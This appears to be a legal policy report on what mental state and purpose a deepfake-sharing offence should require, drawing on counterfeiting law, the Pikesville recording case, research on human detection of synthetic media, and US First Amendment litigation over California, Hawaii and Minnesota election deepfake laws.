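Legislators can require only an intent to have the fake believed, which is the only intent British law requires of someone tendering a counterfeit note. They can also require an intent to harm somebody or, more narrowly, to defraud them. Pennsylvania and Washington combine the weakest requirement about the person's own belief with a fairly strong one about purpose. Pennsylvania requires an intent to defraud or injure, and Washington requires an intent to defraud, harass or the like.

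The purpose requirement protects honest people better when the required purpose is to defraud than when it is to harass or injure. Someone who believes a photograph of damage is real can hardly intend to cheat an insurer with it, so proof of an intent to defraud will usually also prove knowledge. But people often want to hurt somebody with what they believe is the truth. The words "should know" therefore matter most for people who pass on a fake to hurt someone while sincerely believing it is real.

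Purpose can also be hard to prove, because an accused person can claim a harmless one. The consultant behind the 2024 robocall in Joe Biden's cloned voice, for example, said he wanted to warn people about AI.

### One video and five people

Suppose that someone in another state made the video of the election official and uploaded it to a forum for AI hobbyists, saying that it was fake. The man in the earlier examples found it there and posted it to his local group as real. A retired neighbour believed it and forwarded it to her friends to save them a wasted journey. A campaign volunteer noticed that the county's website gave the usual date, thought the video might be fake, and sent it to supporters of the other party anyway. A café owner shared it in good faith, read the county's correction the next morning, and left his post up because it was bringing him followers.

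| Person | Belief about the video | Weakest belief requirement needed to convict | Closest holder of a bad note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Knows it is fake | None weaker than knowledge | A printer |
| First poster | Knows it is fake | None weaker than knowledge | A shopkeeper who spends a note the bank has rejected |
| Neighbour | Thinks it is real | Negligence, if there were clear warning signs | A shopkeeper who gives the note out in change |
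| Volunteer | Suspects it is fake | Recklessness | A shopkeeper who thinks the paper feels wrong and spends the note quickly |
| Café owner | Thought it was real, now knows it is fake | Negligence for the original post; knowledge for anything he does later | A shopkeeper who learns the truth after the note has gone |

The maker knew the video was fake, but he told the forum so and therefore did not pass it off as authentic. If legislators copied the rule for printers who sell counterfeit notes wholesale, his liability would depend on whether he wanted somebody to take the video from the forum and deceive people with it, or just wanted to show off.

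The first poster knew that the video was fake, so prosecutors would have trouble only with his purpose.

The neighbour believed the video was real, so she committed no offence under a rule that requires knowledge or recklessness, just as a shopkeeper commits none by unknowingly giving out a bad note in change. If ten people had already written "fake" under the post, a jury might think she should have realised it was fake, but she would still not be guilty in Washington, because she wanted to help her friends. If she had instead forwarded the video to drive the official out of her job, she might have had an intent to harass, even though she believed the video just as sincerely. The verdict could then depend entirely on whether she should have known it was fake.

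The volunteer is reckless because he saw a substantial risk that the video was fake and had no good reason to take it, since he could have settled the matter by calling the county. If he thought the video was almost certainly fake and did not call because he feared the answer, he would be deliberately avoiding knowledge. Under the British banknote offence, a shopkeeper who spends a note he only suspects is counterfeit is not guilty, because the offence requires him to believe it is. If the volunteer had written "Is this real?" above the video, he would not have presented it as genuine, so his state of mind would not matter.

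The café owner's case is the hardest because he learned the truth only after he had acted. Criminal law normally requires a guilty state of mind at the time of the act, and it punishes a failure to act only where there is a duty to act. But a person who has innocently created a danger can have such a duty. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson. A court might reason similarly about a post that keeps deceiving new readers, since its author can delete it in seconds, whereas a shopkeeper who has already given out a bad note can't easily get it back.

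An American court probably would not treat leaving a post up as "distributing" the video. If the café owner shared it again or assured a doubtful customer that it was real, that would be a new act, done knowing the video was fake. A legislature that wanted to cover inaction could require people to remove or correct a post within a reasonable time of learning that it is fake.

### The Pikesville High School recording

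In January 2024, a recording spread through Baltimore County, Maryland, in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School, seemed to insult Black students and Jewish parents. Police said Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director, had made it with AI to retaliate against Eiswert for investigating a payment of about $1,900 to Darien's roommate.

Price (2024), covering the arrest for *The Baltimore Sun*, reported how the recording spread. At about 10 p.m. on 16 January, someone sent it from an unfamiliar email address to Darien and two physical education teachers. The voice in the recording named one of these teachers as someone who should never have been hired. That teacher forwarded it to a student and several news outlets, and within about half an hour of the email it had gone viral. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news organisation, police wrote that she knew the student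 would spread it rapidly. She also sent it to the NAACP, a civil rights organisation.

The school system removed Eiswert from the school while it investigated. People threatened him online, and police had to guard his house. Some teachers believed the recording and feared that the building was bugged, and one began taking sensitive calls in a car.

Prosecutors charged Darien with disrupting school activities, theft, stalking and retaliating against a witness. He denied involvement when detectives interviewed him. In April 2025 he entered an Alford plea to the disruption charge. The Banner explains that he did not admit guilt but acknowledged that prosecutors had enough evidence to convict him. The judge sentenced him to four months in jail, Newsday reported. Style Magazine's *Baltimore man takes plea deal after allegedly framing a former principal* reports that prosecutors had asked for six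 months. They dropped the other charges under the deal. Eiswert also sued Darien and the school system, and the parties settled on undisclosed terms.

Six months was also the maximum for the offence, which concerns disorder in schools, not forgery. After the arrest, the county's chief prosecutor said state legislators might need to update the law.

The evidence that Darien made the recording was also evidence that he knew it was fake. Detectives traced the email account to his phone number and to an IP address registered to his grandmother. A school technician found that he had used AI tools on the school's network three times, most recently the day before the email.

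When police arrested Darien, they had not charged the teacher who forwarded the recording, and neither Price nor The Banner reported any allegation that she knew it was fake. Pennsylvania's offence would not cover someone in her position, because she did not make the recording. In Washington, a jury would have to decide whether such a person meant to harass the principal and whether she should have realised that the voice was synthetic. The teacher told detectives that she was having professional problems with Eiswert. But an employee who believes she has a recording of her principal making racist remarks also has a good reason to send it to journalists and a civil rights group.

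### How well people can tell

Knowing the speaker may not help people recognise a cloned voice. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants who knew a professor's voice correctly recognised a clone of it only 37% of the time. Many other studies of cloned voices have found accuracy between 60% and 80%. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners did worse than chance with the 16 scam-call excerpts and often judged the human voices to be artificial.

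The results for pictures are similar. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real and 18 AI-generated silent video clips, which they could replay as often as they liked. They were right 60% of the time overall, but only 43% of the time for clips generated from text descriptions. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested 136 lay people on photographs of the kind parties submit in civil disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food. Overall accuracy was 64.8%, but for images from the two strongest generators it was about 50%, no better than guessing.

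Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies of text, images and voices from 2025 and 2026. In 17 of them, researchers doubted that people could identify synthetic media better than chance, while in six they concluded that people could. There is some contrary evidence for video. *Is this real?* reports that people distinguished real videos from deepfakes rather well, and that people with greater internet skills did better. This gives little support for a negligence offence, because a standard based on skilled users would criminalise less skilled people.

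Experiments may also overstate how well people detect fakes in ordinary life, because participants know that some of the material is fake. In one study in Ramos's review, people who had been chatting by text correctly identified whether their partner was an AI 85% of the time if the researchers had warned them beforehand that it might be, and 52% of the time if not. Only 21 people took part, and they were judging conversations rather than recordings, but the result suggests that a warning can help more than being observant.

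The phrase "reasonably should know" fits awkwardly with the rest of the Washington offence. If a forged likeness must be indistinguishable from a genuine recording, nobody could expect a reasonable person to detect it just by watching. The prosecutor would have to rely on something outside the recording, such as an official correction, a label on the copy the accused downloaded, or replies from other users. Those replies may be useful evidence. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026), which examines a Reddit forum where users work together to identify AI-generated material, notes that most experiments test people in isolation.

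But a reply calling a video fake proves little by itself, since people say the same about genuine videos. Participants in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues mistook about 36% of the real clips for AI-generated ones. If the law frightened people into withholding every recording they found suspicious, they would withhold many real ones.

### Why people share false material

People do not always consider whether something is true before they share it. *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (Pennycook, Epstein and Mosleh, 2021) found that a headline's truth had a large effect on whether people judged it accurate, but little effect on whether they intended to share it. The paper attributed about half of the sharing of false headlines to inattention and about a third to mistaken belief. In the remaining 16% or so, people recognised that the headline was false and were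 willing to share it anyway.

If people share deepfakes for similar reasons, an offence requiring knowledge would cover only a small share of that sharing. A recklessness standard would also cover people who, like the volunteer, notice a risk and disregard it, but not those who never think about accuracy. A negligence standard could cover many of those inattentive people and some who are mistaken. However, these figures come from headlines, and a convincing video may mislead a larger share of people.

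Belief still has some influence on what people share. In an experiment with Chinese readers, *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation* found that participants were more willing to share the false claims they had misjudged as true. But a prosecutor cannot infer what someone believed from the act of sharing. *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* notes that people who share false news may believe it, may not have considered whether it is plausible, may not care, or may be trying to deceive others.

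Most motives for sharing false material are not malicious. In *Intervening and reducing sharing of false cancer treatments on social media*, an online experiment, 41% of participants who saw no warning prompts said that a reason for sharing the posts was that they were interesting, and 27% that they might give hope to someone with cancer. Among participants who saw prompts on the posts, the figures were 22% and 15%. People may also share a claim they know is false because it is entertaining or because they expect social rewards, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association. Requiring intent to harm would protect nearly all of these people from liability, including some who knowingly deceive others.

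Politics makes it harder to tell carelessness from bad faith. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, found that people who resisted a deepfake often did so because they disagreed with its politics, not because they could tell it was fake. A partisan who accepts a convenient video without questioning it may be biased, but he is reckless only if he noticed that it might be fake.

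### Whether "should know" is enough

The main argument for a negligence standard is that knowledge is hard to prove. Anyone who passes on a fake can claim to have believed it, and the claim is plausible when the fake is convincing. Forwarding a video may also leave no evidence except the message itself, whereas the maker of a counterfeit note usually leaves plates or paper behind. A negligence standard also encourages people to check a recording before they use it against someone, and the purpose requirement in both states protects those who mean no harm.

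One objection to a negligence standard is that people who avoid checking whether something is fake are already reckless or deliberately avoiding knowledge. A person does not refuse to open a fact-check unless he suspects what it will tell him. Juries can infer that suspicion from his messages, from warnings he received or from the fact that he cropped out a label. Changing the standard from recklessness to negligence would therefore add only people who never noticed the risk, and the experiments suggest that many ordinary people would not notice it.

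Jurors may also judge carelessness unfairly in hindsight. By the time of a trial, experts will have pointed out the flat tone or the missing breaths, and the recording will sound obviously false. Specialists who ran the Pikesville recording through several detection programs told The Banner that they found overwhelming evidence of AI but could not be completely sure. It would be harsh to convict a listener for failing to recognize the fake on the night she received it.

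Recklessness therefore seems the better minimum for a criminal offence. It would cover the volunteer but not the neighbour, however angry she was with the official. Negligence is more defensible in a civil claim, where the person depicted wants compensation or a correction and the defendant does not face prison.

### The American minimum for threats

The US Constitution may require the same choice. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, including one that told her to die. Colorado prosecutors had to show only that a reasonable person would find his messages threatening. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was not enough under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The state had to prove that Counterman had at least "consciously disregarded a substantial risk" that people would view his messages as threatening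 violence.

Kagan accepted that the First Amendment does not protect true threats. She worried that people might hold back lawful speech because they were unsure what the law allowed, feared that a court would make a mistake, or could not afford a trial. Requiring proof of a guilty mind reduces this self-censorship, although she acknowledged that it also lets some dangerous speakers escape liability. She thought that requiring purpose or knowledge would let too many escape while adding little protection for lawful speech.

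Her reasoning applies readily to someone who is unsure whether a video is genuine, and "reasonably should know" is an objective test like the one she rejected. She also relied on defamation law, which requires a public figure to show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court has applied the same rule to criminal libel. A state would therefore have difficulty defending the use of a negligence standard to punish someone for sharing a defamatory deepfake of a governor, however *Counterman* applies to other recordings.

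But the Court was deciding a case about threats, and there are good arguments for limiting its ruling to threats. Colorado did not have to prove that the defendant meant to threaten anyone, whereas Washington has to prove an intent to harass, defraud or do something else unlawful. Washington could argue that this requirement already protects honest people who share a video by mistake. That argument is strong for fraud but weak for harassment, because a sincere critic of an official may well want to make her life unpleasant.

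Washington could also rely on Justice Barrett's dissent, which FindLaw reproduces. She wrote that the government may use an objective test for nearly every other kind of unprotected speech, including misleading advertising. The Federal Docket, a legal news site, notes that she also cited defamation of private individuals. A critique on TeachPrivacy, a privacy-law site, adds that in an earlier civil case the Court accepted negligence for false statements about purely private matters. On that view, a state might be able to use "should know" for a fake recording of a private person's affairs, but not for one of an election official. But a criminal conviction is much more serious than damages, so it is not obvious that the same rule should govern both.

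Even if courts require recklessness, they will have to decide how much doubt is enough. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result in *Counterman*, suggested that courts borrow defamation law's stricter test, under which a speaker must have a "high degree of awareness" that a statement is probably false, or seriously doubt it. The volunteer might avoid liability under that test if he thought the video had only a one-in-five chance of being fake.

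A court that found Washington's negligence standard unconstitutional might strike the words "or reasonably should know" and leave the rest in force. The offence would then require actual knowledge, so the volunteer would not be guilty unless he had deliberately avoided finding out. Legislators who want the offence to cover people like him would do better to write recklessness into the statute.

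## Free-speech limits on punishing deceptive recordings

A recording nearly always communicates something, and a fake one may carry a joke or a political criticism along with the falsehood. Punishing someone for passing it off as authentic can therefore raise free-speech questions that rarely come up in counterfeiting prosecutions. Spending a counterfeit note expresses no opinion, and a law against it leaves people free to say whatever they like about money or the government that issues it. The US Constitution also expressly gives Congress the power to punish counterfeiting.

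### Pictures of money

Free speech became an issue when magazines printed pictures of money. During the Civil War, Congress made it a crime to print or photograph anything in the likeness of a US note, whatever the purpose. In 1958 it allowed pictures in books and periodicals for "philatelic, numismatic, educational, historical, or newsworthy purposes". The pictures had to be in black and white, and either less than three-quarters or more than one and a half times the size of the original. The printer also had to destroy the plates afterwards.

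In February 1981, the cover of *Sports Illustrated* carried a colour picture of $100 bills pouring into a basketball hoop. A Secret Service agent told the publisher, Time, that the Service would have to seize the printing plates, and Time sued. In *Regan v. Time, Inc.* (1984), eight of the nine Supreme Court justices held that federal law's limit on the purposes for which currency could be pictured violated the First Amendment, because officials could not decide whether a picture was newsworthy or educational without judging its message.

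Five justices upheld the limits on size and colour, which officials could enforce without considering what a picture meant. Justice White wrote that the size limit kept pictures from deceiving "the unwary and inattentive". Colour printing needed several negatives and plates, which a counterfeiter could use while claiming they were for a magazine. Time objected that many colour pictures were no use to counterfeiters. White replied that a content-neutral rule of this kind need not be the least restrictive one available.

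The list of purposes that the Court struck down looks much like the public-interest exemption in Washington State's deepfake law, which would also require a judge to decide what counts as newsworthy. But removing the 1958 list would let publishers print more pictures, whereas removing Washington's exemption would make more recordings criminal. A court that objected to the exemption might therefore have to strike down the offence too.

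The banknote rules that survived are harder to adapt to deceptive recordings. An official can check the size of a printed picture of a banknote with a ruler, but has to investigate what happened to find out whether a recording is false. The nearest equivalent to a size limit is a compulsory label, but a label makes the speaker add words the government chose, while shrinking a picture of a banknote leaves its message unchanged.

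### The man who lied about a medal

Xavier Alvarez, a newly elected member of a water district board in southern California, told his colleagues that he had received the Medal of Honor. He had never served in the military, and SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* comments that he lied "for no apparent reason". Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to falsely claim a military honour.

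In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals, violated the First Amendment, but they disagreed about why. Justice Kennedy, writing for four of them, refused to treat false statements as unprotected merely because they are false. He warned that if the government could punish this lie, it could make an endless list of other subjects on which to punish lies, which would give it "a broad censorial power".

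The government had pointed out that the law already punishes people who lie to federal officials, commit perjury or impersonate an official. Faegre Baker Daniels' *Supreme Court Decides United States v. Alvarez*, a law firm's summary, explains that Kennedy's group distinguished those laws because they protect the workings of courts and government as well as the truth. Kennedy also accepted that the law may punish lies told to get money or another material benefit. But the government had not shown that lies like Alvarez's damaged the reputation of military honours, as it feared. A public database of medal winners would have exposed the liars without sending anyone to prison.

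Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, applied a less demanding test, under which a law is invalid if it does more damage to speech than its benefits justify. He observed that most laws against falsehood have limits. Some require proof that the lie harmed a particular person, and others apply only where harm is especially likely. He thought Congress could achieve its aim with a narrower statute.

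Breyer made a point similar to the argument about counterfeiting and trust when he compared the Act with trademark law. A false claim to a medal devalues real medals, much as imitation goods devalue a brand. He agreed that this was a harm, but noted that trademark law mostly concerns commerce and usually requires proof that customers are likely to be confused. If a court took the same view of recordings, general damage to trust would probably not justify a broad offence.

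Justice Alito, dissenting in *United States v. Alvarez*, argued that the original Stolen Valor Act posed "no risk at all that valuable speech will be suppressed". Legislators cannot say this about synthetic recordings, which include a good deal of satire. In 2013 Congress passed a new Stolen Valor Act that, according to Hudson's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Alvarez (2012)*, covers only people who lie about their service to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit.

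The man who posted the fake video of the election official did something more harmful than Alvarez did, because people who believe him may miss their chance to vote. His video also shows an official apparently speaking for her county, which makes it similar to the conduct punished by the impersonation laws that Kennedy accepted. But the man offered his neighbours what looked like evidence of what the official had said, rather than pretending to be her.

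### Forged evidence or false speech

Marc Jonathan Blitz, an American law professor, argues in *Deepfakes and Other Non-Testimonial Falsehoods* (2020) that the First Amendment should give more protection to a lie that rests on the speaker's word than to fabricated evidence. Alvarez's colleagues knew they had only his word for the medal. If he had shown them a forged certificate, they would have thought they had better evidence. The argument also weakens Kennedy's reply about the database, because a deepfake corrupts the records people would use to check a lie.

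This comparison fits satire poorly. A forged certificate has little use except to deceive, but a realistic fake of a politician may be a joke that depends on its realism. However, satirists do not usually offer their videos as evidence. Blitz's argument can therefore justify punishing a person who passes a fake off as real, but it gives much weaker support to a ban on making realistic fakes.

In *Counterfeit Campaign Speech* (2019), the law professor Rebecca Green proposed a narrow ban on fabricated recordings of candidates, which would apply to people who intend to deceive voters. Such a ban would arguably place almost no limit on political debate, because anyone who dislikes a candidate can say so without forging her voice. But inventing words for a politician is also an old form of criticism. A cartoonist who draws a governor holding a sign that reads "Free speech is cancelled" makes a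 point more forcefully than he could in a sentence. He does not need anyone to believe that the governor held the sign, so a ban that required an intent to deceive should spare him. However, if a jury did not recognise the satire, he might have to prove that he did not intend to deceive anyone.

Prosecutors can also establish whether an official spoke certain words more easily than whether her policies are bad for the county, so a ban on fake recordings would not require them to settle political arguments. But they would still choose whom to charge. A prosecutor could pursue fakes of his own party's candidates and ignore fakes of their opponents, even if every conviction were correct. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, denounced a parody video of Kamala Harris, his party's presidential candidate, and then signed laws that would have made it illegal, according to its creator's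 lawyers.

Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron reject a flat ban on deepfakes because digital manipulation is not harmful in itself. They see more room for liability where a deepfake causes a recognised harm such as fraud or defamation. The usual American remedy for a lie is counter-speech, meaning a correction or a better argument, which is milder than prosecution. Chesney and Citron doubt that it can be relied on against a convincing fake recording. Whether it works against deepfakes is largely a question of fact, and California and Minnesota both had to offer evidence on it in court.

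### California's election laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign advertisement, labelled as parody, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it on X without saying that it was parody or made with AI. On 17 September Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed two bills on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued within minutes, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by his lawyers. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, later joined the challenge. A spokesman for Newsom told the Associated Press that satire remained "alive and well in California", as Fortune (2024) reported.

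The first law, AB 2839, was a civil statute. It covered digital media that would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record" and showed a candidate saying or doing something they hadn't, if it was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral chances. It also covered some fakes of election officials and voting equipment. Anyone who received such a recording could sue whoever posted or republished it.

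Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California suspended California's AB 2839 in October 2024. In his preliminary order, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), he found that the law did not use the least restrictive means of serving the state's interests. In August 2025, he permanently barred California from enforcing it against the plaintiffs in his final judgment, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025).

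Mendez applied strict scrutiny, which both sides accepted as the right test. It requires a state to show that a law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The law singled out speech about elections, and it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. The mayor who published a synthetic video of himself rescuing children from a flood would have faced little risk under it. An offence of passing off any fake as genuine would treat both kinds alike, which is an advantage of the counterfeiting model.

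California argued that AB 2839 resembled fraud and defamation laws. Mendez replied that fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie and suffered a loss, whereas a recording could violate AB 2839 without affecting anyone. Defamation concerns injury to reputation, not to something as vague as "electoral prospects", and only the injured person can sue. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group that supported the state, compared the law to bans on impersonating officials but conceded that it "sweeps more broadly".

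Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections. He cited the Biden robocalls, which had told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the 2024 primary. The state lost because it had not shown that milder measures would not work. Its expert said that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to correct. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to two remedies already in use on X: Community Notes, in which users add corrections to misleading posts, and the chatbot Grok. Mendez put the burden of proof on the state, so this was enough for the plaintiffs. He did not have to find that the notes usually reach people in time, so his judgment is not evidence that they do.

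He also suggested how California might write a narrower law. It could punish false speech that actually interferes with voting or intimidates voters, or it could cover only provably false statements about matters such as the time, date and place of voting. The man with the election video made such a statement. AB 2839 did not fit his conduct well, because its provision on election officials concerned fakes that undermine confidence in an election's *outcome*.

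California had tried to protect satire by allowing it with a label saying that the video had been manipulated for satire or parody. The label's letters had to be so large that they would have filled the screen on many videos. Mendez held that this requirement compelled Kohls to speak and "would kill the joke". The state also argued that real parody could not break the law because nobody takes it for an authentic record, but it had earlier told the court that a voter might well have believed the Harris video.

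The second law, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to block or label some deceptive posts about elections. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported that Mendez ruled against it in August 2025. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* explains that he relied on Section 230 rather than on free-speech grounds. That federal statute generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so it would not help a person who passes off a recording himself.

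California asked the Ninth Circuit in January 2026 to reinstate AB 2655. X and the other challengers filed their replies in March. A brief published by Alliance Defending Freedom (2026), a conservative legal group that represents the Babylon Bee, calls the law "a counterproductive solution for a speculative problem". The challengers argue that California never proved that the targeted content had deceived any voter.

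### Hawaii's criminal law

Hawaii's Act 191 was closer to the offence this report is about, because it was criminal and required a guilty state of mind. It applied to anyone who recklessly distributed "materially deceptive media", disregarding the risk that it would harm a candidate or change how people voted. A first offence was a petty misdemeanour, but intent to cause violence made it a felony. A video was exempt only if it showed a prescribed disclaimer throughout, in letters at least as large as any others on screen.

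Dawn O'Brien, who posts about politics and religion, wanted to publish an AI-generated picture of Donald Trump endorsing Hawaii's governor, Josh Green, for re-election. She opposed Green and thought the picture might lose him votes. She and The Babylon Bee sued the state. Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii ruled for both plaintiffs on 30 January 2026, in *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Act was due to apply again three days later, at the start of the state's election season.

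Hawaii had argued that satire was safe under the Act because no reasonable viewer would believe it. Park noted that readers had mistaken the Bee's articles for news and that fact-checkers had investigated them. She found that the Act restricted political speech based on its content and the speaker's identity, so strict scrutiny applied. The Act failed that test, and she permanently barred the state from enforcing it. Clay Calvert, a First Amendment scholar, welcomed the result as a victory for satire (Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*).

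The decision matters for drafting because Hawaii had already adopted recklessness, the standard that the Supreme Court required for threats in *Counterman*. That standard does not protect a satirist, who knows that her picture is fake and hopes it will influence voters. Legislators therefore have to limit what the offence covers as well as specify what the accused must have known.

Hawaii's definition was also too narrow because it covered only an "advertisement", meaning a communication that identified a candidate or ballot question and supported or opposed it. O'Brien's picture arguably qualified, but the video giving the wrong date for the start of voting would not have, because it mentioned no candidate and took no side on a ballot question.

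### Minnesota's law and an undecided question

Minnesota's law is also criminal. The 2023 text, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), applies to anyone who shares a deepfake within 90 days before an election without the depicted person's consent. It requires that the accused knows or reasonably should know that it is a deepfake, and intends "to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election". In 2024, legislators added longer periods and a provision that makes state and local candidates who break the law forfeit the nomination or office.

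Kohls also challenged this law, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared Musk's unlabelled post of the Harris video. On 9 February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, upheld a refusal to suspend the law while the case continued. It did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

The court held that Kohls had no standing, meaning that he had not shown that the law threatened him. Minnesota's definition covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe, and Kohls had labeled his video as parody. He also argued that the law would stop others from sharing his work, but users had shared the Harris video more than 240,000 times. Franson had standing because she had shared an unlabeled copy, but she had voted for the law and had waited 16 months to sue.

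Judges in California and Minnesota thus reached different conclusions about labels on the same video because the states' requirements differed. California prescribed the label's wording and letter size, so Kohls's own label did not comply. Minnesota accepted any label that kept a reasonable viewer from being fooled. Minnesota's approach is much easier to defend because it lets speakers decide how to label their videos.

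Franson's situation shows why the passing-off element matters. She apparently shared a joke that she expected her followers to recognise. If the offence required passing off, a prosecutor would have to prove that she presented the video as genuine. Minnesota's law may require only that the video was realistic and that she wanted to influence an election, which is a usual aim for politicians.

Minnesota submitted two expert declarations arguing that free speech alone could not counteract deepfakes. One of them, by Jeff Hancock, a professor who studies deception, cited an academic article that did not exist. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024) reports that ChatGPT had invented the article and that the district judge excluded the whole declaration in January 2025. The false citation is not evidence about deepfakes either way, but losing the declaration left the state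 with less evidence on a point that it may well have to prove.

X has also sued Minnesota. In July 2025 the trial court put the company's constitutional claims on hold until the Eighth Circuit decided Kohls's appeal, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). Judge Laura Provinzino later dismissed X's claim under Section 230. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that X had not shown it was likely to break the law, because it never shares deepfakes with the specific intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. The intent requirement therefore seems to protect platforms from this offence fairly well.

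The Eighth Circuit has since refused to rehear Kohls and Franson's appeal. Their lawyers say the case is on hold for possible coordination with X's lawsuit. No federal appeals court in these cases has yet decided whether a state may punish people for deceptive election deepfakes.

### Four draft offences

Suppose a state legislature is choosing between four versions of an offence, all of which require the accused to know that the recording is fake. The table shows how each would apply to the election video and to an unlabelled repost of the Harris parody.

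| Draft offence | Election video | Repost of the parody | Likely result in an American court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing any unlabelled fake | Covered | Covered | Unconstitutional |
| Presenting a fake as genuine | Covered | Covered only if the sharer presented it as real | Doubtful, with better prospects in official settings |
| The same, with intent to harm | Covered if losing a vote counts as harm | Covered only if the sharer presented it as real and intended the harm | Depends on how the statute defines harm |
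| The same, with intent to defraud | Not covered if the accused must want money or property | Not covered | Constitutional |

The first draft resembles the French law, under which a fake must be obvious or carry a label. In America it would compel speech and punish people who deceived nobody. *Regan* offers a possible defence, since the Court upheld rules about a picture's appearance without requiring proof that it had fooled anyone. But the government could apply those rules without considering the picture's message, and they did not require *Sports Illustrated* to print a warning. New Hampshire has an election law similar to this draft. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it forbids distributing AI-generated messages within 90 days of an election if the sender knows or should know that they are deepfakes, unless they carry a specified disclosure. That law looks vulnerable after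 the decisions in California and Hawaii.

The second draft applies the British banknote offence to recordings. It answers most of the objections about satire and treats flattering and damaging fakes alike. The main obstacle is *United States v. Alvarez*, because Alvarez also presented something as true while knowing it was false, and his conviction was overturned. To uphold the draft, a court would have to accept Blitz's distinction between a lie and forged evidence. Neither Judge Mendez nor Judge Park had to consider that distinction in this form, since the California and Hawaii laws depended on whether a recording looked authentic, not on whether the accused had presented it as authentic.

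The second draft would be more likely to be upheld if it applied only where somebody has an official decision to make. Giving police a synthetic video of a robbery is much like making a false statement to officials, which Kennedy agreed the law may punish. Submitting a synthetic video to a court resembles perjury. The state would then be protecting a particular process, and would not have to show that each fake reduces public trust in general.

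The third draft depends on what the legislature means by harm. New Hampshire's felony covers deepfakes distributed to embarrass someone, and embarrassing politicians is a normal part of political criticism. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a crude parody of a famous preacher even though a jury had found that the magazine meant to cause him emotional distress. The parody made no factual claim that a reasonable reader would believe. Somebody who passes off a fake as real does make such a claim, so *Falwell* would not necessarily protect him. But a jury that dislikes a satirist may find that he meant to deceive his audience and hurt his target, and a vague definition of harm makes that easier. Minnesota's requirement of intent to influence an election is even vaguer, because everyone who campaigns has that intent.

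A narrower list of harms would be safer: physical injury, financial loss, a false arrest or a lost vote. The Supreme Court said in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. The remark was not part of the decision, but it agrees with Mendez's suggestion. The man with the election video is thus one of the easier people to punish under the First Amendment, although several of the new deepfake laws do not cover him. A law on false voting information would not need to mention AI, and it would also apply if he had sent a text message.

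The fourth draft is the safest. Fraud is one of the oldest exceptions to free speech, and Congress took a similar approach when it rewrote the Stolen Valor Act. But the draft adds little to existing fraud law, and most political and personal deception would remain lawful if courts interpreted intent to defraud as they did in *Saini*.

### Proportionality in Europe

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but allows restrictions that are set out in law and "necessary in a democratic society" for certain aims, including preventing crime and protecting other people's reputation and rights. The European Court of Human Rights asks whether a restriction meets a pressing social need and is proportionate. A law that singles out deceptive content does not face the same presumption against it as it would in the United States. The court also considers the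 penalty, so a fine may be acceptable where a prison sentence would not be.

A European legislature could therefore probably go further towards the first or second draft than an American one, but some governments raised concerns about free expression in the Council of Europe's survey on deepfakes. In Germany, heise online's *Deepfake legal situation* comments that a sexual deepfake will rarely have a lawful use, while a satirical one often may, even if in poor taste. The Bundesrat's draft makes an exception for overriding interests such as art and reporting, and leaves the balancing to the courts.

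The Strasbourg court gives satire considerable protection. In *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007), an Austrian politician had persuaded the national courts to ban the exhibition of a painting that showed public figures in sexual poses, with heads taken from newspaper photographs. The Strasbourg court found a violation of article 10 because satire by nature exaggerates and distorts reality to provoke. But the painting obviously did not show real events, and the court might have been less sympathetic to a lifelike video that its owner presented as real.

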